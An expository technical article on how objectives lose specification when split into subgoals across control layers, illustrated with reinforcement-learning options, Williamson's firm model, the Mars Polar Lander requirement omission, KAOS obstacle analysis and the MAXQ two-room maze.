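# Goal decomposition in layered control: how a top-level objective is passed down to subgoals and where the specification is lost

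## Layers, subgoals and how loss is measured

Hierarchical control divides the work of running a machine or an organisation among several levels, called layers. The top layer receives the objective for the whole system, turns it into smaller targets, called subgoals, and passes them to the layer below, which may divide them again. The bottom layer acts on the world. Aircraft, factories, mobile robots, large firms and many learning systems work roughly this way.

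This arrangement saves a great deal of computation, but it can lose part of the objective. A lower layer works toward its subgoal without access to the objective behind it, so if the subgoal omits something, the layers further down will usually omit it too. We need a way to measure this loss to determine how large it is and where in the chain it occurs.

### Why controllers have layers

A robot that delivers parcels on a university campus might use three layers of control. The route planner holds a map of the footpaths and picks a sequence of junctions. The path follower takes the next junction and works out how fast each wheel should turn to get there. The motor controller then adjusts the current to each wheel until the wheel turns at that speed. Each lower layer also reports to the one above it. The motor controller returns the measured wheel speeds, and the path follower returns the robot's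 position, along with a signal when the robot arrives or something blocks the way.

The layers run at different speeds and describe the world at different levels of detail. The planner might reconsider the route once a minute, the path follower might correct its steering ten times a second, and the motor controller might act hundreds of times a second. The planner's map shows junctions and distances but not wet leaves, and the motor controller has no map. A single controller could in principle compute every wheel current directly from the delivery task, but it would have to plan minutes ahead while reacting within milliseconds, which is rarely practical.

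Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, find the same pattern in flight control, including in the Apollo missions. A Guidance layer computes a trajectory and sends it down to a Control layer, which steers the craft and sends back the tracking error, the gap between the planned and actual paths. The two layers interact only through this exchange. The interface between two layers is the form in which subgoals and reports pass between them. On the delivery robot, the interface below the planner is a list of junctions, and the interface below the path follower is a pair of wheel speeds.

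Matni and colleagues also show how to derive layers from one large problem. They start with the full task of finding a control rule that meets the goal and respects the physics. They then give each layer its own copy of the robot's position and require the copies to agree. Relaxing that requirement lets each layer solve its own piece separately, but the pieces may no longer fit together. In their running example, a small wheeled robot must visit a circle in the middle of a square floor and then go to a corner. The top layer treats the floor as a grid of 14 by 14 cells, and the cells that represent the circle cover less ground than the circle does, so the plan excludes some valid places to stop. The top layer also assumes that the robot can follow any sequence of cells. The middle layer plans with a model that ignores which way the robot is facing, although the real robot can't move sideways.

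They think such a division often reduces performance only slightly. But they concede that engineers still lack quantitative tools for deciding how many layers to use and what information the layers should exchange.

### States, rewards and Markov decision processes

Most of the formal work on subgoals comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour through trial and reward. A state describes the situation at one moment. For a delivery robot, it might include where the robot is, which way it faces and whether the parcel is on board. An action is something the robot can do in that state. A reward is a number given after each action, and the rewards together express the objective. To express the objective of delivering quickly, the reward could be −1 for every second until the parcel reaches the door. A policy is a rule for choosing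 actions in each state, possibly with some randomness.

The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the robot can expect if it starts there and follows that policy:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about 0.35 times as much as one received now. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and the value in the delivery task is minus the expected number of seconds. V* is the best value that any policy can reach from a state.

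A Markov decision process, or MDP, combines a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state, and the expected rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. So if the robot's battery level affects how fast it can drive, the state has to include the battery level.

### Actions that last

An ordinary MDP has no subgoals. Every action lasts one time step, and the policy then chooses again. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added them with a small extension that they called the option. An option is a course of action that can last many steps, and it has three parts:

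- a start set, the states in which the option is available;
- a policy to follow while the option runs;
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

"Drive to the library junction" could be an option for the delivery robot. Its start set is every spot on the paths that lead to the junction, its policy steers along the path, and its stopping rule ends it on arrival. A single action also counts as an option, one that always stops after one step. In the simplest kind of option, the stopping rule depends only on the current state, so the option can't time out. If the robot should give up after two minutes behind a slow crowd, the rule has to depend on what has happened since the option began, which Sutton and colleagues also allow.

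When an upper layer chooses only among options and lets each one run until it stops, its decision problem is a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) rather than an MDP, because its choices take varying amounts of time. Sutton and colleagues prove that this holds for any MDP and any fixed set of options. An SMDP requires states, choices, an expected total reward for each choice in each state, and the joint probabilities of where the choice ends and how long it takes. Options supply all of this, since everything that happens after an option begins depends only on the option and the state where it began. The process is called "semi-Markov" because the Markov property holds at the moments of choice but can fail in between. For example, a robot arm picking up a cup and one putting it down may be in the same state halfway through the movement and still need different next actions.

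The best value that the upper layer can reach with a set of options O then satisfies

V_O(s) = max over options o of E[ r + γᵏ V_O(s′) ]

where r is the discounted reward collected while the option runs, k is the number of steps it takes, and s′ is the state where it ends. Everything between s and s′ has disappeared from the upper layer's problem.

This makes planning much faster. Sutton and colleagues tested it on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with eight options that each lead out of a room to one of its hallways. When the goal was a hallway, two rounds of calculation with these options gave the best policy from every cell, while two rounds with single-step moves reached only the cells near the goal. The researchers then moved the goal to the middle of a room. Planning with the hallway options alone could no longer solve the task, because no option led there. When they added the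 single-step moves back, planning worked again and was still faster than with those moves alone.

A restricted set of options can lower the best value an agent can achieve. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* makes the same point about hierarchies imposed by a programmer, which may be unable to represent the best policy. A hierarchy can still do badly as a whole when it is recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask has the best policy for its own terms. Later methods address the problem by learning options from the top-level reward.

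### Splitting the loss into three parts

Specification loss is the best achievable value minus the value achieved, with both measured by the top-level objective. To find out where it arises, one can put two more values in between. Suppose the robot's objective is to deliver as fast as possible, at −1 per second, and that the times come out like this:

| Value | What it measures | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|
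| V* | The best the robot could physically do | 300 s |
| V_I | The best orders that fit through the interface, faithfully executed | 340 s |
| V_C | The orders the planner really gives, faithfully executed | 365 s |
| V_A | What happens | 380 s |

The fastest way runs across an open square, but the interface is a list of footpath junctions and there's no way to write "cut across the square" in it. That costs 40 seconds. The planner then works from old travel times and picks a slow footpath, which costs 25 more. Finally the path follower takes the bends more slowly than it was supposed to and loses another 15. In symbols:

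V* − V_A = (V* − V_I) + (V_I − V_C) + (V_C − V_A)

The bracketed terms are the loss at the interface, the loss in choosing and the loss in execution. They always add up to the total loss, because V_I and V_C each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancel out. If the system has more than two layers, one can treat everything below the planner as a single lower layer, then divide the loss in execution again at the next interface down, still measured in seconds of delivery time.

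*Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) formally defines and bounds the loss at the interface. In its setting, the upper layer sends a goal, which is a point in some simplified description of the world, and the lower layer turns that goal into behaviour. The loss is the best value achievable without this restriction minus the best value achievable with it, measured at the state where the gap is largest. In the simplest case, if for every action some goal produces nearly the same next state, with the probabilities differing by at most ε, the loss is at most 2γ/(1 − γ)² times ε times the largest possible reward. At γ = 0.9 that factor is 180, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.11. Still, it shows that an interface can leave out a lot about the world so long as some goal exists for every effect that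 matters.

The loss at the interface can't be negative, since whatever the robot does under orders it could also do without them. Neither can the loss in choosing, because V_I already assumes the best choice. The loss in execution can be negative, because departing from a bad order can improve the result. Suppose the planner sends the robot to a junction at the end of a pointless detour, and the path follower cuts the corner and arrives after 350 seconds. Faithful execution would have taken 365, so the loss in execution is −15 and the total falls to 50.

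In an example from Sutton and colleagues, a traveller crosses an open plane from start to goal using seven options, each of which leads straight to a landmark. The best route that runs every option to its end takes 600 steps, while the best route of any kind takes 425. They then let the traveller drop an option partway whenever switching to another has a higher value, and they prove that this rule never makes the route worse. The traveller now cuts corners and needs 474 steps. If an order means "go all the way to this landmark", the loss at the interface is 175 steps, the loss in choosing is zero and the loss in execution is −126, for a total of 49.

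Permission to switch early could also be considered part of the interface. The interface is then richer, and switching early isn't disobedience. The total is 49 steps on either reading, but how it is divided depends on what an order means, which has to be settled before assigning blame.

A similar choice comes up when the lower layer can't achieve its subgoal. In *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems*, Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a slow planner that uses a simple model and a fast controller that tracks the plan on a detailed one. The planned path avoids an unsafe area, but the real path strays into it because the real system has limits and dynamics that the simple model lacks. The sensible convention is to count execution as faithful when it comes as close to the subgoal as the system allows. Any remaining deviation then counts as loss in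 choosing, provided that the interface allowed a safer path. *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* (2024) instead bounds the overall shortfall with one term for how far the two levels' policies are from the best ones and a separate penalty for subgoals that the lower level can't reach. Both levels work to reduce that penalty.

The upper layer may also adapt its orders to a particular worker. A planner that has adapted to a corner-cutting path follower might place its junctions wide of the corner to compensate. Judged against a perfectly faithful follower, those orders look poor, so the account shows a loss in choosing and a gain in execution even though the pair works well together. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate this kind of dependence in a small gridworld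 with a reward of −1 per step. An upper policy trained to commit to each subtask scores −12 when it commits and −11 when it may reconsider at every step. A policy trained to reconsider at every step scores −8 when it may do so, but −14 when it has to commit.

Liu and Jing divide the gap between −8 and −12 into a "policy" part of 3 and an "execution" part of 1. These terms resemble the ones used above but refer to different losses. Their execution part is the loss from sticking to a subtask until it ends, whether or not the worker does it faithfully. Because they hold the set of subtasks fixed, they leave out any gain from a better set.

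The total loss, V* − V_A, is an upper limit on the loss caused by dividing the controller into layers. V* is the best value the machine could reach, and any real controller without layers would also fall short of it, so some of those 80 seconds might have been lost anyway.

### When the objective itself is wrong

All of these values are measured using the objective the top layer received, so they can't show whether it was the right objective. Suppose the university asked for fast delivery and forgot to mention that the parcels hold glassware. The robot takes the best route at full speed over the cobblestones, and all the glassware breaks. Specification loss is still zero, because the robot did what the objective rewarded and the university made its mistake before any layer passed anything on.

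Now suppose the objective did include a penalty for breakage, but the planner could send only junctions and the path follower drove over the cobblestones at full speed. This time the broken glass counts as specification loss. The loss is in choosing if the planner could have chosen a smooth path and didn't. If every path has cobbles and the interface has no way to specify a slower speed there, the loss is at the interface.

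A useful test is to imagine a single capable controller acting directly on the same objective. If it would also break the glass, the objective is at fault. Real cases are often harder to judge, because people seldom write everything they want into the top-level objective, and it can be unclear whether a missing condition was ever part of it.

### How loss compounds: Williamson's model of the firm

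Economists found the same problem in chains of managers. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that control loss keeps firms from growing without limit. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) quote his argument in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. Part of the argument rests on experiments by Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed on a story or a drawing, each working from the previous version. In one series, a drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat after eighteen copies.

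In the model, control is the fraction α of a superior's intentions that a subordinate satisfies. A firm with n levels has n − 1 hand-offs, and if every hand-off keeps the same fraction, the share that survives to the bottom is αⁿ⁻¹. With α = 0.9, the share falls to 0.81 after two hand-offs, 0.73 after three and about 0.66 after four, so a five-level firm carries out roughly two thirds of what its head intends. The loss occurs even when subordinates share their superiors' aims, and conflicting aims increase it.

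If an organization has n levels and each manager directs s people, useful output grows as (αs)ⁿ⁻¹ while the wage bill grows as sⁿ. Whenever α is below 1, wages eventually outgrow output, so the organization can add only so many levels before another one loses money.

The model assumes that every hand-off loses the same share and that losses at one level never make up for losses at another. The first assumption is easy to relax. If one hand-off keeps 90 per cent and the next keeps 95, then 85.5 per cent survives. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* reports simulations of firms with 3 to 11 levels, including cases where control gets worse from level to level. The second assumption is more doubtful. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend it by arguing that an instruction garbled at one level is unlikely to be corrected at the next. That's hard to dispute for pure copying, but a layer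 that can observe the world has information beyond the message. The traveller who cut corners between landmarks, for example, recovered most of the loss that following the orders would have caused.

α also doesn't measure value. Control in Williamson's sense is a share of intentions, and some intentions matter more than others. The lost tenth might be a preference about paperwork or the one condition on which everything else depends. The figure of 0.66 shows how quickly small losses build up along a chain, but it doesn't measure how much they matter to the top-level objective.

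Reports passed up the hierarchy can also be distorted. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated a superior and a subordinate who exchange slightly garbled orders and answers over 100 rounds of decisions, and control collapsed permanently in eight of ten runs. This result depends heavily on how they modelled distortion. Control collapsed only when they made distortion grow faster as the questions got worse, and not when the quality of the answers depended linearly on the quality of the questions.

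Evidence from real organisations suggests that loss is not equal at every hand-off. *The transmission of control through organizational hierarchy* uses 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare two kinds of supervision. Output control, where a superior checks results, passed through three levels with relatively little loss. Behaviour control, where a superior oversees how people work, showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. The paper's explanation is that behaviour control depends on local conditions, which differ between levels. These measures of consistency don't show which kind of control served the organisations better.

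## Mars Polar Lander, where a requirement was passed down incomplete

Mars Polar Lander was a NASA spacecraft for studying the climate near the south pole of Mars. On 3 December 1999 it turned its antenna away from Earth to enter the Martian atmosphere, as planned, and never made contact again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, appointed a board to investigate. The board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives the most probable cause: the software registered a jolt in the landing legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still 40 metres up.

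The layers in this case were groups of engineers. Systems engineers decided what the whole lander had to do and turned that into requirements for each part, a process called requirement flowdown. Software designers at Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, then wrote the landing code from the software requirements. This document was the interface between the two groups, much as text is when language-model agents hand tasks to each other. The software requirements left out one sentence of the system requirements.

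### Stopping the engines on time

The lander was meant to descend on a parachute, unfold its three legs at about 1,500 metres, drop the parachute and come down the rest of the way on twelve engines. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or they could tip the lander over. Each leg therefore had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the first leg to signal contact would stop the engines. This made the shutdown quick, but a false signal from any one leg could stop the engines in mid-air.

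When a leg swung into place, the movement usually triggered a false signal from its sensor for a few hundredths of a second or less. In one JPL account, the project understood this behaviour and required the software to ignore it. In another, the systems engineers and software designers were unaware of it. The dates help to reconcile these accounts. The systems engineers wrote the requirement in September 1996 as a general protection against broken sensors and possible false signals. A test in June 1997 then recorded the actual signals, and the board suspected that the mechanical engineers didn't pass the result on in time.

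### The two sets of requirements

The table sets the system requirements beside the software requirements that Lockheed Martin derived from them, both in paraphrase.

| System requirements | Software requirements |
|---|---|
| Read the three sensors 100 times a second, starting before the lander enters the atmosphere, to keep the load on the processor constant | Check the three sensors 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing |
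| Do not use the sensor data until the lander is 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40 metres) | No counterpart |
| Test each sensor before using its data, and leave any failed sensor out of the decision to stop the engines | On enabling landing detection, mark a sensor as bad if it shows touchdown on two readings in a row |
| Decide that the lander has touched down from two readings in a row by one sensor | Signal a landing after two readings in a row from any good sensor |
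| No counterpart | Be able to check for touchdown whether or not landing detection is enabled |

The requirement in the second row would have protected the lander. The systems engineers had included it to guard against false signals, but they did not state that reason, and the software document left the requirement out.

The omission was dangerous because of the requirement in the first row, which had the software read the sensors throughout the descent, including when the legs unfolded. The systems engineers wanted this because sudden changes in processor load had caused trouble on earlier missions. If the software had started reading the sensors at 40 metres, the false signals would already have ended.

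### How the code stopped the engines

The landing code kept a touchdown flag for each leg, a stored value that was either true or false. The board reconstructed what would have happened:

1. About twelve minutes before the lander reaches 40 metres, the program starts, sets every flag to false and marks every sensor as good.
2. Every 10 milliseconds, it reads each sensor. If the new reading and the previous one both show touchdown, it sets that leg's flag to true.
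3. The legs unfold at about 1,500 metres. A false signal lasts for two readings and sets a flag to true. The signal dies away and the sensor reads correctly again, but no line of code sets the flag back to false.
4. About a minute later, the radar detects that the lander is at 40 metres. The program looks for sensors that are showing touchdown at that moment and would mark them as bad. The false signal ended long ago, so the sensor passes.
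5. The program enables the engine shutdown. It finds a true flag and a good sensor, and it stops the engines.

At that point the lander would have been falling at about 13 metres per second. Martian gravity, about three eighths of Earth's, would have accelerated it to about 22 metres per second over the remaining 40 metres. The planned touchdown speed was 2.4 metres per second.

The fix took one line in the code for a lander that NASA was preparing for 2001. The program sets the flag to false in every cycle before it compares the latest two readings, so an old signal can no longer stop the engines.

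The chance that a false signal would set the flag depended on its length. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could never cover two readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. Between those lengths, the result depended on when the signal began. If the start time is random, a signal of L milliseconds covers two readings with probability (L − 10)/10, which is 20 per cent for 12 milliseconds and 60 per cent for 16.

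Tests on the lander's own legs and on a development model produced false touchdown signals averaging 5 to 33 milliseconds, and most of the deployments would have stopped the engines early. Six deployments produced no false signal, though the engineers suspected a faulty sensor or leg in those. The development model had also been deployed so many times that its signals might no longer have matched the real lander's. Engineers therefore unfolded the legs of the 2001 lander twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. Each test included one signal longer than 20 milliseconds, and one such signal was enough to lose the lander.

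### Where the loss arose

If the four software requirements are interpreted literally, the code met them all. The fourth calls for two readings in a row but doesn't specify how recent they must be, so two readings from a minute earlier satisfy it. On this interpretation, the designers correctly implemented the requirements they were given, and the loss occurred earlier, when the sentence about 40 metres was left out of the document.

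NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) puts more of the blame on the lower layer. It identifies inadequate software design and testing as the underlying cause, though it also notes that no software requirement called for clearing false signals. A designer who thought about what the flag was for might well have cleared it without being told to.

The missing sentence may also have been harder to pass from the system requirements to the software requirements because it stated what the software must not do. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, observes that standards and industry practice often forbid such requirements. The system requirements contained one other prohibition, that a failed sensor must not count towards the decision, and it reached the software document as a positive instruction to mark bad sensors and use good ones. This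 evidence is suggestive at most, because the board printed only a small part of the specification.

Every other system requirement about the touchdown sensors got through, but losing this one was enough to destroy the lander.

### Why the tests missed the fault

Lockheed Martin's engineers reviewed the touchdown code on 30 June 1997, two weeks after the leg test that had recorded false signals. The engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't at the review, and nobody there considered how a false signal would affect the code.

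The missing sentence also weakened the later tests. Engineers wrote the unit tests to verify the stated software requirements, so none of them covered the missing requirement. The engineers also simulated a sensor stuck permanently on. The program marked it as bad, ignored it and stopped the engines at the true touchdown, which gave the team some confidence in the design. They didn't simulate a sensor that came on briefly and went off again.

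The best chance to catch the problem came on 4 June 1998, when engineers unfolded the legs with the flight software running. JPL thinks the false signals probably occurred, but the software couldn't receive them because an error in a drawing had caused the sensors to be wired incorrectly. The technicians noticed something was wrong when they pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing and the software detected nothing. They corrected the wiring and repeated the footpad test successfully, but they didn't unfold the legs again, which might have shown that the software also detected false touchdowns.

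The project was short of money and people. NASA wanted the lander for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, an earlier mission that was already cheap. Many developers worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and many key technical areas each depended on a single person. The board thought these conditions had caused communication between groups to break down.

### How certain the cause is

The lander sent no data during its descent, so the case for early engine shutdown rests on the code and on the later leg tests. JPL considered 33 possible failures and rated seven plausible, including a loss of control from fuel shifting between the tanks, a landing site too steep or rocky to survive, and a parachute that settled over the lander. The board found the evidence for early shutdown compelling but couldn't exclude the others. NASA's independent team concluded that early shutdown was almost certain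 if the lander got as far as the powered descent.

The lack of data also resulted from how NASA had divided its objective. The project's managers had a rule against spending on anything that didn't contribute directly to a safe landing. Sending data during the descent wouldn't have helped this lander, so they left out that capability, and senior managers agreed. But the wider Mars programme planned to send spacecraft every 26 months and needed to learn from each one, and the project's subgoal didn't include that need. The board judged the decision defensible for the project but not for the programme.

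### When a set of subgoals is complete

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that turns people's aims into specifications, has a formal test for gaps like the one in the touchdown requirements. In a method called KAOS, which van Lamsweerde and Letier use in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, engineers split a goal into subgoals until one person, device or program can take responsibility for each. The split is complete if the subgoals, together with stated facts about the domain, entail the parent goal:

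{G₁, G₂, …, Gₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

Here G is the parent goal, G₁ to Gₙ are the subgoals, and Dom is the set of facts that hold regardless of what the software does, such as physical laws. The symbol ⊨ means that G must be true whenever everything to its left is true.

Some subgoals may fall to people or equipment outside the software. *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2003) gives the example of an emergency cooling system in a nuclear plant, which should inject water when the pressure is low, except during a normal start-up or cool-down. The software can't tell when the plant is in either phase, so an operator has to press a button to block the injection. The proof that the system meets its goal therefore depends on the assumption that the operator presses the button at the right times and at no others.

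For Mars Polar Lander, the relevant part of the parent goal was:

- **G:** The engines stop only after a leg has touched the ground.

G is only half of what the engineers wanted, since a lander that never stopped its engines would satisfy it too. The other half, stopping within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, needs subgoals of its own. To achieve G, the software requirements amounted to this:

- **R:** The engines stop only after a good sensor has shown touchdown on two readings in a row.

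R doesn't entail G without a fact that connects the sensor to the ground. The designers appear to have relied on this one:

- **D:** A good sensor shows touchdown on two readings in a row only if its leg is on the ground.

R and D together do entail G, so on paper the refinement was complete. But D was false, because a good sensor could also show touchdown while its leg was unfolding. The most that the engineers could truthfully have written was a weaker fact:

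- **D′:** Below 40 metres, a good sensor shows touchdown on two readings in a row only if its leg is on the ground.

R and D′ don't entail G, since the two readings could come from 1,500 metres. Closing the gap takes a stronger requirement:

- **R′:** The engines stop only after a good sensor has shown touchdown on two readings in a row below 40 metres.

The missing sentence would have turned R into R′. The documents also left out how the sensors actually behaved, which helps explain how the sentence could disappear unnoticed. Anyone who believed D would have seen no need for the 40-metre limit. Leveson makes the related point that the designers or reviewers might have spotted the omission if they had known what the requirement was meant to prevent.

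### Looking for obstacles

The entailment test can't show that a stated fact is false. In obstacle analysis, analysts look for such facts by asking how each goal or assumption could fail. Van Lamsweerde and Letier define an obstacle to a goal G as a condition O that, together with the domain facts, entails that G fails. O must also be consistent with those facts, so that it could really happen.

One example is based on a real aircraft incident. The goal is that a plane moving on the runway can use reverse thrust to brake. The software detects this movement from the turning of the wheels, so the design assumes that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving on the runway. To find obstacles, the analyst negates the assumption and looks for reasons a plane might move on the runway while its wheels don't turn. The wheels might not be down, they might be blocked, or the plane might be sliding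 on a film of water.

The same procedure works on D. Its negation is a good sensor that shows touchdown on two readings while its leg is in the air, and the analyst would ask what could cause that. The method's checklists of common obstacles also include information that was correct when a program received it but is out of date by the time the program uses it. A closely related question is whether the stored flag could still be true after the signal had gone, and asking it would have revealed the fault.

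Once engineers have found an obstacle, they can remove it, make it rarer or limit the harm it does. For the lander, they could have cleared the flag, as the 2001 code does, or started reading the sensors only at 40 metres, which would have made the processor load less steady. They could also have changed the hardware so that unfolding the legs no longer triggered the sensors.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried their method on the London ambulance dispatching system, which failed twice in late 1992. The obstacles they derived covered the problems that had occurred and many others that could have. But they reconstructed the system's goals from the official inquiry into those failures, so the exercise doesn't show that analysts would have found the same obstacles beforehand.

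A list of obstacles is complete if the goal must hold whenever none of them occurs, but analysts can judge this only from what they know about the domain. In the runway example, the list of three obstacles is complete only if wheels that are down, unblocked and not sliding on water always turn. If something else can stop them, logic alone won't reveal it, and someone has to think of the missing cause or discover it in a test.

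Anticipating the obstacle may not be enough either. After NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to work out how the polar lander could fail. Their fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, included a premature signal from a touchdown sensor. According to JPL, the experts had no concerns about the signal after Lockheed Martin described the software and its tests. Leveson argues that fault trees suit parts that wear out and aren't very effective against design errors, which are the only errors software has. This tree did include the right failure, but the experts relied on a description of the code that turned out to be wrong.

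Simulating a brief signal from one leg before the lander descended to 40 metres would have exposed the fault. An engineer working on the 2001 lander later ran this test by accident. The engineer pressed the button that simulated touchdown too early and released it immediately, but the engines still shut down prematurely.

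## The MAXQ maze, where every subtask is solved optimally and the whole is not

Mars Polar Lander lost part of its specification as it was passed down between layers, but a layered system can also fall short of its objective when every instruction arrives and every lower layer does its job as well as possible. Dietterich (2000), in *MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, shows this with a robot that has to cross two rooms. The robot takes the quickest way out of the first room and then the quickest way to its goal, but from some starting squares the whole trip is longer than necessary.

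### A maze with two doors

The robot can move north, south or east, and each move has a reward of −1, so the top-level objective is to arrive in as few moves as possible. Two doors connect the rooms. Just beyond the upper door the robot is 2 moves from the goal, and just beyond the lower door it is 6 moves away. This small grid has those distances:

```
         left room           right room
         A   B   C           D   E   F
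row 1    .   .   .   door    *   .   G
row 2    .   .   .    |      .   .   .
row 3    .   .   .    |      .   .   .
row 4    .   .   .    |      .   .   .
row 5    .   .   .   door    *   .   .
```

The asterisks mark the squares just beyond the doors, and G is the goal. The programmer splits the task into two subtasks. Exit applies in the left room and ends when the robot reaches either asterisk. GotoGoal applies in the right room and ends at G. A root task runs Exit and then GotoGoal. Both doors count equally for Exit, so its best policy is to take the nearer one.

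The table gives the number of moves from each square in column C.

| Start | To leave by the upper door | To leave by the lower door | To the goal by the upper door | To the goal by the lower door | Moves lost by taking the nearer door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 0 or 4 |
| Row 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Row 5 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

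From row 4, the robot can leave the room through the lower door in two moves, but it then needs six more to reach the goal. Going up would have taken six moves in total. Trips from columns A and B are two moves and one move longer, respectively, but the losses are the same.

In row 3 the doors are equally near, so both choices are optimal for Exit, but one of them adds four moves to the whole task. From a random starting square in the left room, the best routes average 6 moves. The robot takes 0.4 more on average when ties go to the upper door and 1.2 more when they go to the lower one. Dietterich notes in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that different ways of breaking ties can give solutions of different value, so the proof that the learning method settles on one solution requires a fixed tie-breaking order.

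In one run of Exit, the robot can lose at most 6 − 2 = 4 moves, the extra distance beyond the nearer door, because taking that door never adds moves inside the left room. A subtask with only one possible end state loses nothing in this way. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, an earlier version of Dietterich's paper, previous researchers had missed the problem because each of their subtasks had a single end state.

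The specification is lost at the interface between the root task and the subtask. The robot carries out the subtask of leaving the room perfectly, but the root task can't specify which door it should use.

### Global, hierarchical and recursive optimality

There are three standards by which to judge a policy for a task with subtasks:

- A globally optimal policy earns the highest total reward of any policy.
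- A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest total reward of any policy that fits the hierarchy.
- A recursively optimal policy is one in which each subtask has the best policy for its own rewards, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

A policy fits the hierarchy if it uses only the actions that each subtask allows and lets each subtask run to its end. In the maze, always leaving by the upper door fits the hierarchy and gives a shortest route from every square, so it is both hierarchically and globally optimal. But it isn't recursively optimal, because from row 4 the robot takes four moves to leave the room when it could leave in two. Taking the nearer door is recursively optimal but neither hierarchically nor globally optimal.

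A recursively optimal policy also has to fit the hierarchy, so the values of the three always come in this order:

V(recursive) ≤ V(hierarchical) ≤ V*

The gap on the right is the performance lost by restricting the robot to the hierarchy, and the gap on the left is the performance lost by optimising each subtask without regard to what comes after it. In the maze, only the left gap is above zero.

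### How MAXQ splits a value into parts

MAXQ is Dietterich's method for learning in a hierarchy of subtasks that a programmer designs. The programmer gives each subtask an end condition, a list of the actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward for each state where it can end. A pseudo-reward is an extra number used only while learning the subtask, to mark some end states as better than others. The Exit subtask can end in two states, both with a pseudo-reward of 0.

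The method rests on one equation:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here i is a subtask, s is the current state, and a is a child of i, meaning an action or smaller subtask that i can use. Q is the total reward expected from running a and then finishing i. V(a, s) is the reward expected while a runs. C(i, s, a), the completion function, is the reward expected after a ends and before i ends. If the task discounts later rewards, C also includes the discount for the time a takes.

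In the square at row 4 of column C, with the root task as i and Exit as a, leaving by the lower door gives a V of −2 and a completion value C of −6, for a total of −8. Leaving by the upper door gives −4 and −2, for a total of −6. The learning algorithm chooses Exit's policy using V alone, so it prefers the lower door, even though the total is worse. The completion values belong to the root and don't affect how the robot learns to leave the room.

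The child's value can be split again in the same way, down to single actions. Dietterich demonstrates this on the Taxi task, which has since become a common test problem. A taxi drives on a 5-by-5 grid with four squares marked red, green, blue and yellow. A passenger waits at one marked square and wants to go to another, or occasionally to the same one. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up the passenger and put the passenger down. The reward is -1 for each action, -10 for an illegal pick-up or put-down, and 20 for delivering the passenger.

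The root task has two subtasks, Get and Put. Get consists of driving to the passenger and picking them up, and Put consists of driving to the destination and putting them down. Both use the same driving subtask, Navigate, which takes one of the marked squares as its target.

Suppose the taxi is one square south of red, where a passenger is waiting to go to blue. The taxi needs one move to reach red, one action for the pick-up, seven moves to reach blue and one action for the put-down. That costs 10, and the delivery earns 20, so the state is worth 10. MAXQ reaches the same figure by adding four parts:

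- −1 for moving north;
- 0 for completing Navigate, since the taxi has arrived;
- −1 for completing Get, which still needs the pick-up;
- 12 for completing the root task, which is 20 minus the 8 actions of Put.

### Why accept the weaker optimality

A recursively optimal policy can be worse than a hierarchically optimal one, but it lets the robot learn each subtask without knowing what the subtask is for. The best door depends on where the goal is. If G moved to the bottom right corner, the lower door would be better. A policy for the nearer door needs 15 entries, one for each square in the left room. A policy for the best door would need 225 if the goal could be on any of the 15 squares on the right. The nearer door is also a reasonable choice for any goal, so the robot can learn Exit once and use it in many tasks.

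The saving is larger in the Taxi task, which has 500 states from combinations of 25 taxi positions, 5 passenger locations (including inside the taxi) and 4 destinations. Standard Q-learning, called "flat" because it uses no hierarchy, estimates a value for every action in every state, so it has to store 3,000 numbers. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* counts the numbers MAXQ has to store, first when every subtask uses the full state and then when each subtask ignores the parts of the state that are irrelevant to it.

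| What MAXQ stores | Full state | Irrelevant variables left out |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward of each single action | 3,000 | 8 |
| Completion values in Navigate | 8,000 | 400 |
| Completion values in Get | 1,000 | 104 |
| Completion values in Put | 1,000 | 104 |
| Completion values in the root task | 1,000 | 16 |
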